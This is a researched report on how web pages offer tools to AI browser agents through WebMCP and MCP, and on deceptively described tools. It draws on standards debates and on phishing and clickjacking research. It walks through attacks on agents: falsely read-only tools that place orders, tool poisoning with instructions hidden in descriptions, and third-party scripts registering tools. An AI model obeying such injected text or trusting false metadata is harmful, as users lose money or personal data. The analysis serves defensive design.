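# Websites That Offer Deceptively Described Tools to AI Agents

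## How web pages offer tools to AI agents

A browser agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person in a web browser. The user types a request, such as to find a cheap flight to Lisbon or reorder printer ink, and the agent works through the websites. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Philippe Le Hegaret, 2026) is a strategy paper for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web. Le Hegaret writes that agents have gone from reading the web to acting on it over the past two years, and that every major AI platform has a browser that an agent operates.

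Agents have mostly used websites roughly as people do. The agent looks at a screenshot or the page's underlying code, works out what each button does, and simulates a click. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP*, Google's main page on the newer method, calls this "actuation" and warns that one task may take many steps, any of which the agent can misread.

The newer method lets a web page offer tools to the agent. A tool is a function, a piece of program code that does one job. Its author gives it a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs. The agent calls the function directly instead of using the page's buttons. In Google Chrome Labs' appointment-booking demonstration, *WebMCP*, three tools replace about forty page elements that the agent would otherwise have to interpret.

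An agent chooses a tool by reading its metadata: the name, the description, the list of inputs and any labels. The tool's author writes all of this, and it may be untrue. Tom Jones, commenting in a W3C security discussion, quoted a warning from the notes on the new method that there is "no guarantee" that a tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior. Below, a "false description" means metadata that misstates what the tool does. How much harm it can do depends on how the tool reaches the agent and what the agent can see when it calls the tool.

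### MCP and WebMCP

Tools reach agents in two main ways. The older is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which programs known as servers offer tools to agents of any kind, in a browser or outside it. The newer is WebMCP, a draft browser interface by which a web page offers tools to a visiting agent. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, the draft itself, likens a page that uses the interface to an MCP server whose tools run in the page's own script. The resemblance is close where the shape of a tool is concerned. Klepper and Kulikowski (2026), in *When to use WebMCP and MCP*, set out for Google's developers where the two part company, and the points that bear on deception are these:

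| | MCP | WebMCP |
|---|---|---|
| How tools reach the agent | The user or the agent's app adds a server | The page registers them once someone opens it |
| Where the code runs | On the server | In the page, inside the user's browser |
| Whose login it uses | The server's own credentials | The user's current session |
| How long tools last | As long as the server is up | Only while the page is open |

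The first row matters most here. Somebody who connects an MCP server has chosen a particular supplier, perhaps carelessly, and could have looked it up first. A WebMCP tool becomes available when the user simply visits a page. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users that they have nothing to install and that ChatGPT discovers a page's tools automatically. ChatGPT does ask permission before it interacts with a website, and users can open a list of the site's tools from an arrow in the address bar. But the permission covers the website, and users can grant it without reading any of the tool descriptions.

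The two methods are also becoming less distinct. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, now offers a script that registers the tools of a site's existing MCP server on the site's pages. Will Rowe shows in *Give any website a WebMCP interface* that the script copies each tool's name, description and input list unchanged. Every visiting agent that supports WebMCP then receives descriptions that previously reached only the people who had connected the server.

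### One call from start to finish

The booking demonstration makes a convenient honest example. A user asks the agent to book a consultation for Tuesday at two.

1. **The page registers the tool.** A script in the page hands the browser a name, a description, an input schema (a formal list of the inputs that the function accepts) and the function itself. According to Chrome for Developers' *Imperative API*, registration requires the name, description and schema. The author can add annotations, which are labels about the tool's behavior. The best known is readOnlyHint, which marks a tool that changes nothing. Google Chrome Labs set it to true for the tool that lists free appointments and to false for the one that books.

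2. **The agent reads the metadata.** It asks the browser for the tools currently on offer and receives their names, descriptions and schemas.

3. **The agent picks a tool.** Its language model compares the user's request with what the authors have written. The fields do not all carry the same weight. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on this interface, the researchers ran ablation experiments, which vary or remove one component at a time, and found that some fields swayed the agent's choice more than others.

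4. **The agent supplies the inputs.** For the booking these are a date, a time, a name and an e-mail address. An agent may have a good deal more to give. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides from Microsoft, assumes that agents can hold a user's browsing history and even payment information.

5. **The browser runs the function.** It does so inside the page and in the user's logged-in session. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) explains that a tool has the same access as the page's other code and does not get around the site's login or permission checks. That limits a tool to what the page could do anyway, which on a shopping or banking site is a lot.

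6. **A result comes back.** The function returns some data or a sentence of text, and the agent carries on from there.

At steps two, three and four, the agent has only the author's claims to rely on. These include the schema, since a list of required inputs is a claim about what the function needs. The sixth step provides little evidence of what the tool did, because the author also decides what the function returns, and a tool can do one thing and report another. The actual result of step five may appear on the visible page, if the page displays it, or in an order history or a bank statement. Angie Jones (2026), in *Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP*, counts the shared page as a strength of the design because the person can watch the agent's work and correct it. This helps with a mistaken form entry, but less with a payment, which the person sees after it has gone through.

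The browser has the code of a tool's function, but inspecting it often reveals little about what the tool does. The booking function in the demonstration is a single line that forwards the inputs to the company's server. Cloudflare's script gives every tool it copies from an MCP server the same function, which sends that server a request with the tool's name filled in. A tool that lists products and a tool that deletes an account would then have identical code in the page apart from the tool's name, and the code that does the listing or deleting would be on a server that neither the browser nor the agent can inspect.

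In security guidance for people who write tools, Chrome for Developers (2026) notes that the tool's author sets the readOnlyHint annotation, which helps an agent decide when to ask the user for confirmation. An untrue hint can therefore lead the agent to act without giving the user a chance to review the action.

### A cart tool that places the order

An online shop's page might offer a tool whose name and description indicate that it shows the cart total. The tool takes no inputs and is annotated as read-only, but its function places the order. A shopper with a saved card asks her agent for the cart total. The agent calls the tool because it is the only one that fits, then reports the total, which may be accurate. She learns of the purchase from the confirmation email. The purchase is an undeclared effect, meaning something the tool does that is missing from its metadata.

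Shopify's *WebMCP tools* include an accurately described get_cart, which returns the cart's contents and totals, and proceed_to_checkout, which takes the shopper to the checkout page. The checkout page then registers its own tools, which let an agent place the order. An agent on an ordinary shopping trip therefore already encounters both tools that read data and tools that spend money, and it tells them apart by their metadata. OpenAI has ChatGPT ask for confirmation before any purchase and does not let a site's text waive this requirement. That rule works if ChatGPT recognizes the call as a purchase, but the metadata in the cart example give it no reason to do so.

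The cart tool's description is false, but it contains no instruction to the agent. A different cart tool might only show the total, as its description says, but the description could also tell the agent to disclose the shopper's home address in a later call. That added passage is an injected instruction, which is text placed where an agent will read it to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers call this tool poisoning when the text is in a tool's metadata. Chrome for Developers (2026), in guidance for people who build agents, lists hidden instructions in tool names, parameters and descriptions as one of two routes of attack. The other is instructions in a tool's results, for instance when an honest site passes along a user comment that contains them. According to the guidance, both work because a language model takes in text as one sequence in which instructions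 and data look alike.

A filter that searches for commands could flag the poisoned description but would miss the false one, which contains only an ordinary sentence about a cart total.

Honest developers produce mismatches too. Huang gives the example of a tool named finalizeCart. An agent might take that to mean settling the cart's contents so that the shop can calculate shipping, while the developer meant buying them. The name fits both meanings. Current advice to developers may make such mismatches more common. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports recommended limits of 30 characters for a tool's name and 500 for its description, which allow a clear sentence or two but leave little room for exceptions.

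A true description may also go out of date. Suppose the cart tool only showed the total when its author described it, but a later redesign combined the total with one-click ordering and nobody updated the description. A notice to browser developers on Chromestatus, the feature tracker for the Chromium project that Chrome and Edge are built on, acknowledges a risk that sites will have to duplicate existing functions to offer them as tools. The engineers hope most tools will be thin wrappers around code that already runs the visible page. Otherwise, a site has to maintain two versions of the same action, and one can change without the other. InfoQ describes a related problem, in which a refund tool works as its author intended but applies an old refund policy. The agent then carries out the wrong action without getting an error.

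A deliberately false tool description and an outdated one can look identical to an agent, with the same wording, the same underlying function and the same charge to the user's card. The difference is in what the writer knew, which neither the agent nor an outside researcher can observe. A count of tools that don't behave as described therefore doesn't show how many are fraudulent.

Some tool descriptions are both false and injected instructions. For example, the shop might offer a tool described as a compulsory step before checkout, when the shop has no such requirement and the tool is really used to collect the shopper's contact details. The description is false, and it also works as an injected instruction because it steers the agent into a call the user never wanted. The wording does not help to decide between the two categories, because honest sites also have compulsory steps and need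 to tell agents about them. Shopify writes its descriptions expressly to tell the agent when to use each tool, and instructs developers to have the agent refresh its list of tools on reaching checkout. The invented step is an attack because the requirement does not exist, but an agent cannot find that out from the metadata alone. A study that classifies attacks by whether they contain instructions would count this one as tool poisoning, while a study that classifies them by truth would count it as a false description. Both would be right, so totals from the two kinds of study cannot simply be added together.

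### The site's owner and the stranger's script

The dishonest party in the cart example was the shop. A site's owner writes the description and the function, controls the server behind them, and can make all three agree. This is partly an old problem, since a dishonest shop could always put a misleading label on a button. The owner is also relatively easy to identify, because the charge carries a merchant's name and the customer knows which site she asked the agent to visit. OpenAI recommends that people interact only with websites they trust, which is sensible advice against a dishonest owner.

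It does much less against the other deceiver, a third-party script on an honest site. Websites routinely load code from advertising, analytics and customer-service companies into their own pages. Browsers separate sites by origin, meaning the scheme, host and port of a web address, and a script loaded this way runs with the page's origin no matter who wrote it. It can therefore register tools just as the site's own code can. A visitor who trusts the site, even with good reason, then also trusts a description that the site's owner may never have read.

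An iframe shows one site's page inside another's, as many embedded maps and videos do. Microsoft states that an iframe from a different origin cannot register tools by default, and that the surrounding page has to grant it permission. A script that the page loads into itself needs no such permission. Filters by web address also miss tools registered by such scripts. More broadly, the developers of agent-browser, a program that agents use to operate a browser, caution that restricting tools to approved domains does not stop a page from lying about a tool's effects.

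Outside scripts, such as Cloudflare's and Shopify's, already commonly register tools on websites for legitimate reasons. In *Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP*, the vendor nekuda reports checking several stores by hand in July 2026, including Reebok and Fenty Beauty, and finding the same tools on all of them. A script from Shopify's servers had registered the tools, and the merchants had not written the descriptions. Microsoft also offers a special token for companies whose embedded content appears across many sites, according to *WebMCP*, its sign-up page for a trial of the interface in the Edge browser. An agent therefore cannot treat a tool as foreign to a site merely because its code came from another company.

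A script can also change a page's tools during an agent's task. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* describes a separate class of attacks that inject no instructions but change which tools the agent can see and call. Pages also have good reasons to change their tools, as Shopify's do at checkout. Angie Jones recommends that an agent's software review a tool again whenever its identity or schema changes. She adds that the study used a software stand-in for the browser interface and an agent without a visible browser window, so a browser with built-in support may behave differently.

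### Adoption by December 2026

WebMCP is in use on live sites but is still experimental. The W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, which publishes the draft, states that the draft is neither a W3C Standard nor on the standards track. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, reports that the group decided only in May 2026 to begin early review with the W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups, and that several of the interface's basic commands changed or disappeared during the year.

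In June, Chrome for Developers (2026) opened an origin trial in Chrome 149. An origin trial is a time-limited program in which websites sign up to use an unfinished browser feature with real visitors. According to Chromestatus, the engineers planned to run the trial through Chrome 156 and estimated general release in Chrome 157. On November 5 the unofficial guide *WebMCP* still listed both Chrome and Edge as in trial. Microsoft's sign-up page had listed November 17 as the end of the Edge trial, but in its documentation of December 2 Microsoft still invites live sites to register and offers the feature for testing in Edge 159 and later.

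The largest step by websites came on August 5, 2026, when Shopify announced in *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026) that its ten tools were live on every storefront built with Liquid, the template language of its standard shops. Merchants didn't have to install anything. According to the chronology in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, Cloudflare's preview followed a day later, and OpenAI enabled ChatGPT's desktop browser to use such tools on August 25. Google had announced in May that Gemini, its assistant in Chrome, would support WebMCP "soon" (Chrome for Developers, *15 updates from Google I/O 2026*, 2026).

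Firefox and Safari do not support it. Search Engine Journal found that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was neutral and that the developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, were opposed, partly over privacy and security. The guide's November table lists both positions as under discussion.

It is much harder to establish how often agents call these tools. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* tracks how many of the 200,000 most popular domains have adopted WebMCP and other standards for agents, but that figure doesn't measure tool calls. In August, Search Engine Journal found no figures on tool calls, completed tasks, errors or purchases in what OpenAI and Shopify had published.

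## What standards documents and browser makers say about false descriptions

The engineers designing WebMCP had warned in their notes by November 4, 2025 that a tool's declared intent may not match its behavior. Tom Jones (2025) quoted this warning and concluded that agents need a separate layer to check results against intent. Otherwise, he wrote, an agent could start ordering goods from Amazon on his credit card.

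Huang put the issue under the heading "misrepresentation of intent" in slides dated November 10. His example was the finalizeCart tool, which an agent might call for a shopper who only wanted to look at her cart. He was mainly interested in who would be to blame. The agent might be at fault for failing to infer the right meaning, or the site might be responsible for choosing a clear name and testing it with different agents, perhaps in different languages. The site might also simply blame the agent. A note on the slide reads "noted to not really be a security concern".

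The slide gives no reason for that remark. The remark is reasonable when an honest developer has chosen a bad name, since the dispute is then about responsibility. But the same heading also covers a shop that picks a name because agents will misread it, and the shop's customers would surely call that a security problem.

### The draft's security section

At its November conference, the group resolved that WebMCP needed a threat model, an account of who might attack it and how. By December 11, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025), the group had adopted Huang's notes on security and privacy as a living document. Huang thought they were 70 to 80 percent of the way to identifying the threats. He also said there was no way to check the tools because pages supply them dynamically.

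The draft itself included little of this by late February. Di Maio (2026), writing from another W3C group, found the security section empty except for a TODO comment linking to the separate document. She advised developers to keep WebMCP tools off live sites until WebMCP had a defined security model. Shopify turned on its tools across its standard storefronts about five months later.

By June the draft had a security and privacy section. The group's answers to the W3C's security questionnaire on WebMCP refer to passages on tools that ask for too much personal data, tools as targets of attack, and mitigations. The passage on agents carrying information from one site to another was still a TODO. The warning about declared intent had also moved into the draft. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* reproduces a statement in which WebKit's developers quote the warning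 from the specification.

In the questionnaire, the group acknowledged that the draft contained no normative guidance (rules or recommendations with formal standing) against the misuse of tools that perform sensitive operations such as purchases. In the review thread, victorhuangwq's *Add security and privacy questionnaire*, one reviewer had suggested stating plainly that the design does not defend against this risk. Huang did not want to rule out later protections, but the reviewer answered that admitting the gap would not rule them out.

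W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records that on June 25 the group approved its materials and resolved to send WebMCP to the W3C's architecture, privacy and security reviewers. The Technical Architecture Group (TAG) handles the architecture review, examining how proposed features would affect the web as a whole. Its log, W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), shows that in September Lola Odelola pointed her TAG colleagues to an issue from Nick Doty, a W3C privacy chair, about security and privacy problems for which the WebML group had still provided no mitigations.

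Minutes and drafts are good evidence of what the designers knew about false descriptions, when they knew it, and whom they expected to deal with the problem, mostly agent developers. They don't show how common false descriptions are or how often they succeed. The largest number in the TAG's log is Google's August figure of about 172 million tool registrations by script in the Chrome trial. A page registers its tools again each time someone opens it, so the figure largely reflects traffic and doesn't measure how many descriptions are false.

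### Whether tools give a dishonest site new power

Huang's slide left its remark unexplained, but WebMCP's developers have since defended a broader version of it. Pieced together from the questionnaire, its review thread and an August call with the TAG, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A site controls its own page, including the wording of every button and the code behind it.
2. It can therefore already mislabel a button, or add a form field for information it does not need.
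3. Agents already use buttons and forms on people's behalf, so a dishonest site can already deceive them.
4. A tool is ordinary page code and can do only what the page could do before.
5. Tools therefore give a dishonest site no new power, and protection has to come from somewhere else, chiefly the agent.

Dominic Farolino, who works on WebMCP at Google, argued to the TAG that abandoning the proposal would not remove the problem, because a careless agent can type a Social Security number into a pizza site without WebMCP. He added that no browser interface could stop an agent from reading someone's email and entering personal details on the wrong website.

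The claim about page code is largely right, since registering a tool brings in no new code. But the reviewers got the group to change one answer. The group now says WebMCP does create a new way to run scripts, because an agent can call the page's functions directly. This doesn't let the code do more than it could before.

The argument is weaker when it equates a false tool description with a false button label. A tool has a field, readOnlyHint, that lets the site tell the browser that using the tool changes nothing, and an ordinary button has no such field. The group acknowledged in the WebMCP questionnaire that this hint may cause an agent to skip a confirmation step. Experiments are needed to show how often agents do so, but if they do, the site gains some influence over whether the user is asked to confirm, which a misleading button did not give it.

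Tools can also be harder for users to see than buttons. A person who watches an agent click a button can read its label, but the TAG warned in interim comments on October 26 that users might not know which tools a page offers, or whether it offers any, without asking the agent. ChatGPT's list of site tools helps only people who open it. The page also may not change when a tool runs. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026) points out that addToCart, the specification's standard example, calls the shop's server directly without changing the page.

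A confirmation prompt does not show the user everything she would have seen without the agent. The browser refers to a tool by its title, which the site writes, so a shopper might approve a purchase that a trustworthy-looking browser window labels as a cart total. The group discussed this in December 2025, when members worried that malicious sites could exploit having their own wording appear in the browser's privileged interface.

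Another objection, raised by Huang, is that a site could use a tool's inputs to build profiles of anonymous visitors without their explicit consent. Huang compared two versions of a tool called get_dresses. One takes a size and a price, and the other also takes the shopper's age, location and pregnancy status. Neither description has to contain a false statement, but the longer list implies that a dress search needs all those details. An agent with access to them might fill them in without asking. The WebMCP documents that Huang quoted described something similar as a convenience. In their example, the user never states her size, but the agent knows it from earlier personalization and can convert it to European units.

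In the review thread, the developers answered that an agent might reveal the same things in an ordinary HTML form. Another participant replied that an agent can share data without the person explicitly doing so. Both are right because they are comparing the tool with different things. An agent calling get_dresses is clearly riskier than a person filling in a form, since most people would stop at a question about pregnancy. The difference is smaller when an agent fills in the form, but the user might still notice the odd question because the form is on the screen, and the tool's input list usually isn't.

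The argument holds for what a dishonest site can do, but much less well for its chances of getting away with it. TAG member Matthew Atkinson separately objected on the August call that a feature built into the web platform should improve on the present situation, and that leaving the security questions unresolved would make it worse. Sarah Drasner, speaking for the proposal, thought that WebMCP was such an improvement and that reviewers should compare agents with and without it. Idan Levin, whose company nekuda has published a benchmark favorable to WebMCP, later added that an agent working through the visible page has to read more untrusted text, and that a dedicated interface provides one clear place to control and monitor it. That reasoning is plausible for injected instructions but weaker for false descriptions, because an agent can read a false description in full through a dedicated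 interface and still believe it.

### Who may vouch for a tool

The designers of MCP had a similar dispute over annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, recounts how co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what a client, the agent's side of the connection, could do with an annotation it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to distrust hints by default. A client may rely on hints from a server it has reason to trust.

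The July 2026 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), still says that clients "MUST" treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. It says only that clients "SHOULD" show the user a tool's inputs before sending them and ask her to confirm sensitive operations. An earlier overview, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), says the agent's software "must" obtain explicit consent before calling any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and under the specification's own conventions such words are binding only in capitals. The overview also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these principles.

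Chrome's guidance for people who build agents recommends assuming that a WebMCP tool changes something unless its description or readOnlyHint clearly states otherwise (Chrome for Developers, 2026). MCP has a similar default, under which a tool with no annotations is assumed to be able to change things, possibly destructively. But under MCP's rule, a read-only label counts only if the client already trusts the server. Chrome's recommendation, as worded, has no such condition, so a site could avoid the caution by falsely describing its tool as read-only.

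The description and the annotation of the cart tool that places the order each meet Chrome's exception. An agent that followed only Chrome's sentence would have no reason to ask the shopper anything. An agent following MCP's rule would disregard the annotation unless it had reason to trust the shop. Chrome's sentence is one item on a longer list of defenses, which includes a second model that checks each planned call against the user's request.

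However, MCP's rule would be difficult to apply to web pages. The maintainers report in their March post that most clients trust a server once it is installed and make no finer distinction, but WebMCP has no installation step. An agent's developer would have to either distrust every site's annotations, which would make readOnlyHint useless for skipping confirmations, or find another basis for trust. The developer could trust familiar web addresses, but that would also mean trusting tools registered by any outside script on the page.

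*ToolAnnotationsSchema*, in the official MCP TypeScript SDK, warns that even a tool's title may not describe it faithfully, and advises clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. Neither the warning nor the advice settles how an agent should treat the tool's description, which it still has to read because it has little else to choose by.

Some hints are safer to believe than others. In its guidance for tool authors, updated in September, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends a consequentialHint for actions such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. Believing a false consequentialHint only leads to an unnecessary question, whereas believing a false claim that a tool is read-only may lose the user money. But a dishonest author will leave consequentialHint out, so it mostly protects the customers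 of honest sites.

### WebKit and Mozilla

WebKit's developers formally opposed WebMCP on June 11, 2026. WebKit opposes a specification when it considers it harmful in its current state, and its positions can change. The developers' statement quotes the warning about declared intent as an argument against the whole design. They argue that, despite WebMCP's promise of reliability, the agent still picks a tool from a name and description that are "ambiguous and unverifiable". If agents struggle to use a site, the developers would rather fix the page's HTML and ARIA, the labels that tell screen readers what the parts of a page are.

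*Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes WebKit's Mike Wyrzykowski, who raises the deeper objection that an agent acting for a user is in effect assistive technology, like a screen reader. It should therefore operate the site as the user would, and the site should not treat it differently. Wyrzykowski was writing about architecture and accessibility, but the principle also bears on deception, because a site that has to give agents and people the same labels cannot easily give them different information.

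WebKit's remedy would not ensure that labels are true, because a site's owner also writes the HTML and ARIA, and many ARIA labels never appear on the screen. In the TAG's June discussion, Atkinson said that people were already filling ARIA attributes with text meant for agents. Some TAG members favor a compromise in which the group finishes WebMCP's declarative version first. In that version, the developer marks up an existing form and the browser works out the tool's inputs from the form's fields. A get_dresses tool made that way would have to show its question about pregnancy on the page. The site's code could still decide what happens when the agent submits the form, so a form described as showing a cart total could still place an order.

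Mozilla has been less definite. In June, a Mozilla reviewer proposed a neutral position, to be revisited once there was evidence of how sites use the feature, and Search Engine Journal found the position listed as neutral in August. Mozilla defines neutral as being unconvinced of a proposal's merits but seeing nothing significantly negative in it. Farolino told the TAG in October that Google was changing the interface to win Mozilla's support and asked the TAG to wait for an updated position. According to *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility*, Mozilla's reviewer left open whether WebMCP makes a tool and its page more likely to diverge, or whether that risk exists whenever a language model drives a browser.

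## What phishing and clickjacking research found about misleading labels

Phishing and clickjacking are older forms of web deception that resemble falsely described tools. A phishing site misrepresents who runs it, usually by copying the look of a bank or shop so that visitors type in their passwords. A clickjacking page misleads visitors about what a click will do by showing them one button while they press another, which generally belongs to a different site.

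Clickjacking is a closer match than phishing for the cart tool that places the order. With both clickjacking and the cart tool, a label describes one action, but the shopper or her agent triggers another under her own login. Rydstedt, Bursztein and colleagues (2010), in *Busting Frame Busting*, distinguish phishing from clickjacking by where the victim logs in. A phishing victim gives her password to a fake site, whereas a clickjacking victim has already logged in to the real one. They classify clickjacking as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program that holds one party's authority ends up using it for another. An agent that calls a falsely described tool also fits that definition.

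Phishing resembles the earlier step, when the agent reads a tool's metadata and decides what to believe. Visitors to a phishing site judge it largely by material its author supplied, and agents choose tools the same way. Phishing also resembles the case where a third-party script registers a tool on an honest site, because the agent is then wrong about whose tool it is.

### Signs that people had to notice

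In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst published what they described as the first empirical evidence on which phishing tricks succeed. They showed 20 websites to 22 university students and staff. Seven sites were genuine, nine were copied from real attacks, three were fakes built for the study, and the last was included to trigger a browser warning. The participants knew that some sites would be fake, and their only task was to say which. On average they judged 11.6 of the first 19 correctly, compared with the 9.5 expected from random guessing.

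The most convincing fake was a copy of a bank's homepage, at an address that looked almost the same as the real one. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants. Seventeen participants cited the page's content as a reason for their verdict, and a couple of them pointed to an animated bear, which one thought would take a lot of effort to copy. Six clicked on a certification company's logo, which opened a genuine page confirming the real bank's certificate, but any site could have linked to that page. The participants who got this site wrong had an average confidence of 4.2 out of 5, against 3.0 for the two who got it right.

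Five participants looked only at the content of the pages and never at the address bar, and they had the five lowest scores. An agent that chooses a tool by its metadata is in much the same position. Some participants gave more weight to a padlock drawn inside the page than to the browser's own padlock. An agent could make a similar mistake with WebMCP's readOnlyHint, which looks like a safety signal but comes from the site.

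Seventeen of the 22 people also rejected a genuine E*Trade page for mobile users, which had a plain design and another company's web address. More suspicion would presumably have led people to reject more genuine sites. This matters for tools because Shopify and other outside companies already register honest ones on their customers' sites.

The sample was small, at 22 people, and none of them stood to lose anything. Dhamija and colleagues argued that real victims would do worse than the participants because nobody tells them to look out for fakes. But people may be more careful when their own money is at risk, and a study published the following year tested this.

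Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators*, recruited 67 customers of a single bank and gave them ordinary online banking tasks. Some customers used their own accounts. Others played the part of a fictional customer with a test account, and about half of these also read that their character worried about security. As the tasks went on, the researchers made the connection look less and less safe:

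1. They removed the HTTPS signs, meaning the padlock and the "https" that show an encrypted connection. All 63 people whose behavior they could verify entered their passwords.
2. They replaced the customer's chosen picture with a maintenance notice. The bank displayed this picture at login so that customers could recognize the real site, and had told them repeatedly not to log in without it. Of 60 people, 58 logged in anyway.
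3. They put a full-page browser warning in place of the password page. It advised against continuing, and 30 of 57 people continued.

People were less likely to go past the warning page when they were using their own accounts. Eight of 22 did so, compared with 22 of the 35 who were playing a role. The 2006 experiment may therefore overstate how careless people are. But 23 of 25 customers still logged in to their own accounts when the picture was missing. The results don't show which of the three signs works best, because everyone encountered them in the same order and had two chances to grow suspicious before the warning page appeared.

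One participant said he ignored the warning page because he then saw the right picture. Several companies had told customers that the picture meant it was safe to log in, so a sign meant to protect him helped lead him to ignore a stronger one.

### Warnings that interrupt

For *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong wanted participants who weren't thinking about security, so they advertised a study of online shopping. They had 60 people buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent a phishing email that appeared to come from the shop and asked the buyer to visit a link about the order. The link led to a fake login page, and browsers responded to it differently.

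Nine of the ten people who saw no warning entered their details on a fake page. So did nine of the ten who used a version of Internet Explorer with a passive warning, a small box that gave them no choice to make. The box could take several seconds to appear, and anyone already typing might dismiss it without seeing it. Internet Explorer's active warning filled the screen and made users choose between leaving and continuing, and 9 of the 20 people in that group entered their details. Firefox's active warning dimmed the page and displayed a similar choice in front of it, and none of the 20 people in that group entered their details.

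The gap between the two active warnings seems to come partly from habit. Half of the Internet Explorer group thought they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar page for expired certificates, which people had learned to click through at work or on university sites. Participants who recognized a warning were more likely to ignore it. Each group already used its assigned browser, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, although the researchers found none in age, sex or hours spent online.

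Two people in the Internet Explorer group never read the warning. They closed the window, went back to the email and tried the link again, four or five times, until they decided that the website was broken. They didn't give away their passwords because the browser wouldn't show the page unless they chose to continue. Egelman and colleagues call this failing safely, and recommend designing warnings so that people who don't read them are still likely to be protected.

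However, the results only show how people behave once the browser has identified a fraud. The researchers had arranged for their fake sites to be on each browser's list of known phishing sites, so the hard part, detection, was already done. No browser has an equivalent way to detect that a tool's description is false.

Training people to be more watchful seems to add little. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months among more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organization. Trained employees fell for the messages less often than untrained ones, but the difference was less than two percentage points. The employees were at work and using their real email accounts, so the objection about role-playing doesn't apply.

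### The discovery of clickjacking

Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman coined the term "clickjacking" in 2008. They planned to present the attack at a security conference in New York that September, but withdrew the talk after Adobe asked for time to fix one of its products, according to Dark Reading's *Disclosure of major new web clickjacking threat gets deferred* (2008). In an October 3 interview, CGISecurity's *Jeremiah Grossman provides more details on clickjacking attack* (2008), Grossman said that one of their demonstrations had turned out to rely on an undisclosed flaw in Adobe's software. Adobe (2008) rated the flaw critical and told people to update Flash Player, then a common browser add-on for video and games.

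Clickjacking affected much more than Flash. Grossman's *Top 10 Web hacking techniques* describes how an attacker's page can place an invisible button from another site under the visitor's mouse, so that a click on something visible lands on the button instead. The hidden button might send a bank transfer or accept a friend request. Grossman and Hansen had used the method to switch on a person's webcam and microphone.

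Grossman told CGISecurity that browser makers had reportedly known about the weakness behind clickjacking since 2002, and Rydstedt and colleagues trace it to a Mozilla bug report from that year about transparent frames. Users could do very little about it. Computerworld's *FAQ* passed on only a few concrete suggestions, one of which was to switch to Lynx, a text-only browser from 1992. Grossman thought that ordinary users would find an attack incredibly hard to detect and would struggle to describe it even if they noticed it. A shopper whose agent has called a mislabeled tool may have the same trouble.

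### How protection moved from the page into the browser

Most clickjacking attacks loaded the victim site in a frame, so websites tried to keep their pages out of other sites' frames. At first they used frame-busting scripts, which checked whether the page was inside a frame and, if so, tried to break out of it or blank the content.

Rydstedt and colleagues looked for code meant to stop other sites from framing a page on the 500 most popular websites. They found it on 14 percent of them and on 60 percent of the top ten, and they defeated every version. The code was vulnerable mainly because it had to run inside a frame on the attacker's page, where the attacker could interfere with it in several ways. Some sites also protected their main pages but forgot their mobile versions. MySpace allowed Google's image search to frame its pages, but image search had no frame protection of its own, so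 an attacker could reach MySpace through Google. The researchers offered a better script but warned that it might be vulnerable to attacks they didn't know about.

In January 2009, Microsoft had already added a different kind of protection to a preview of Internet Explorer 8. Microsoft's *IE8 Security Part VII* illustrates it with a mock web shop that offers one-click purchases. A malicious page loads the shop in a frame and covers the laptop on sale with a picture of a cat. A visitor who is logged in to the shop clicks on what she sees and unknowingly buys a laptop. To prevent this, the shop can send its page with a short instruction, a header called X-Frame-Options. The value DENY prevents the browser from displaying the page in any frame, and SAMEORIGIN allows it only when the outer page has the same origin. The browser follows the instruction before it shows anything, so the visitor sees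 the cat and an error message, with no order button to press by mistake.

The check no longer depends on a script running inside a hostile site's frame, and the visitor doesn't have to notice anything. The original header could not name other sites that were allowed to frame a page, which was awkward for companies that use several domains. Mozilla's Content Security Policy, a broader set of rules that a site can send to the browser, solved this with frame-ancestors, which lists the origins that may frame the page.

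Both rules work only for sites that send them. When Microsoft announced its header, Hansen thought it would do little good, if any, according to Computerworld's *Researcher*. Low adoption in the early years partly supported his view. Rydstedt and colleagues considered the header highly effective but found it on only three of the 500 sites they studied. *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes* (2012), a study of about two million pages, found that about 15 percent of sites had any protection against clickjacking.

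### Checking the click itself

Some buttons, such as Facebook's Like button, have to work inside frames on other sites, so the browser can't simply refuse to display them there. In 2012, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues proposed a defense for such buttons in *Clickjacking*. (This is Lin-Shung Huang, not the Huang of the WebMCP slides.) A site marks a button as sensitive. When someone clicks it, the browser compares that part of the screen with a picture of how the button looks on its own, and discards the click if the two differ. The browser can also check that the button has been visible long enough for a person to react, and that a fake pointer hasn't misled the user about where they are clicking.

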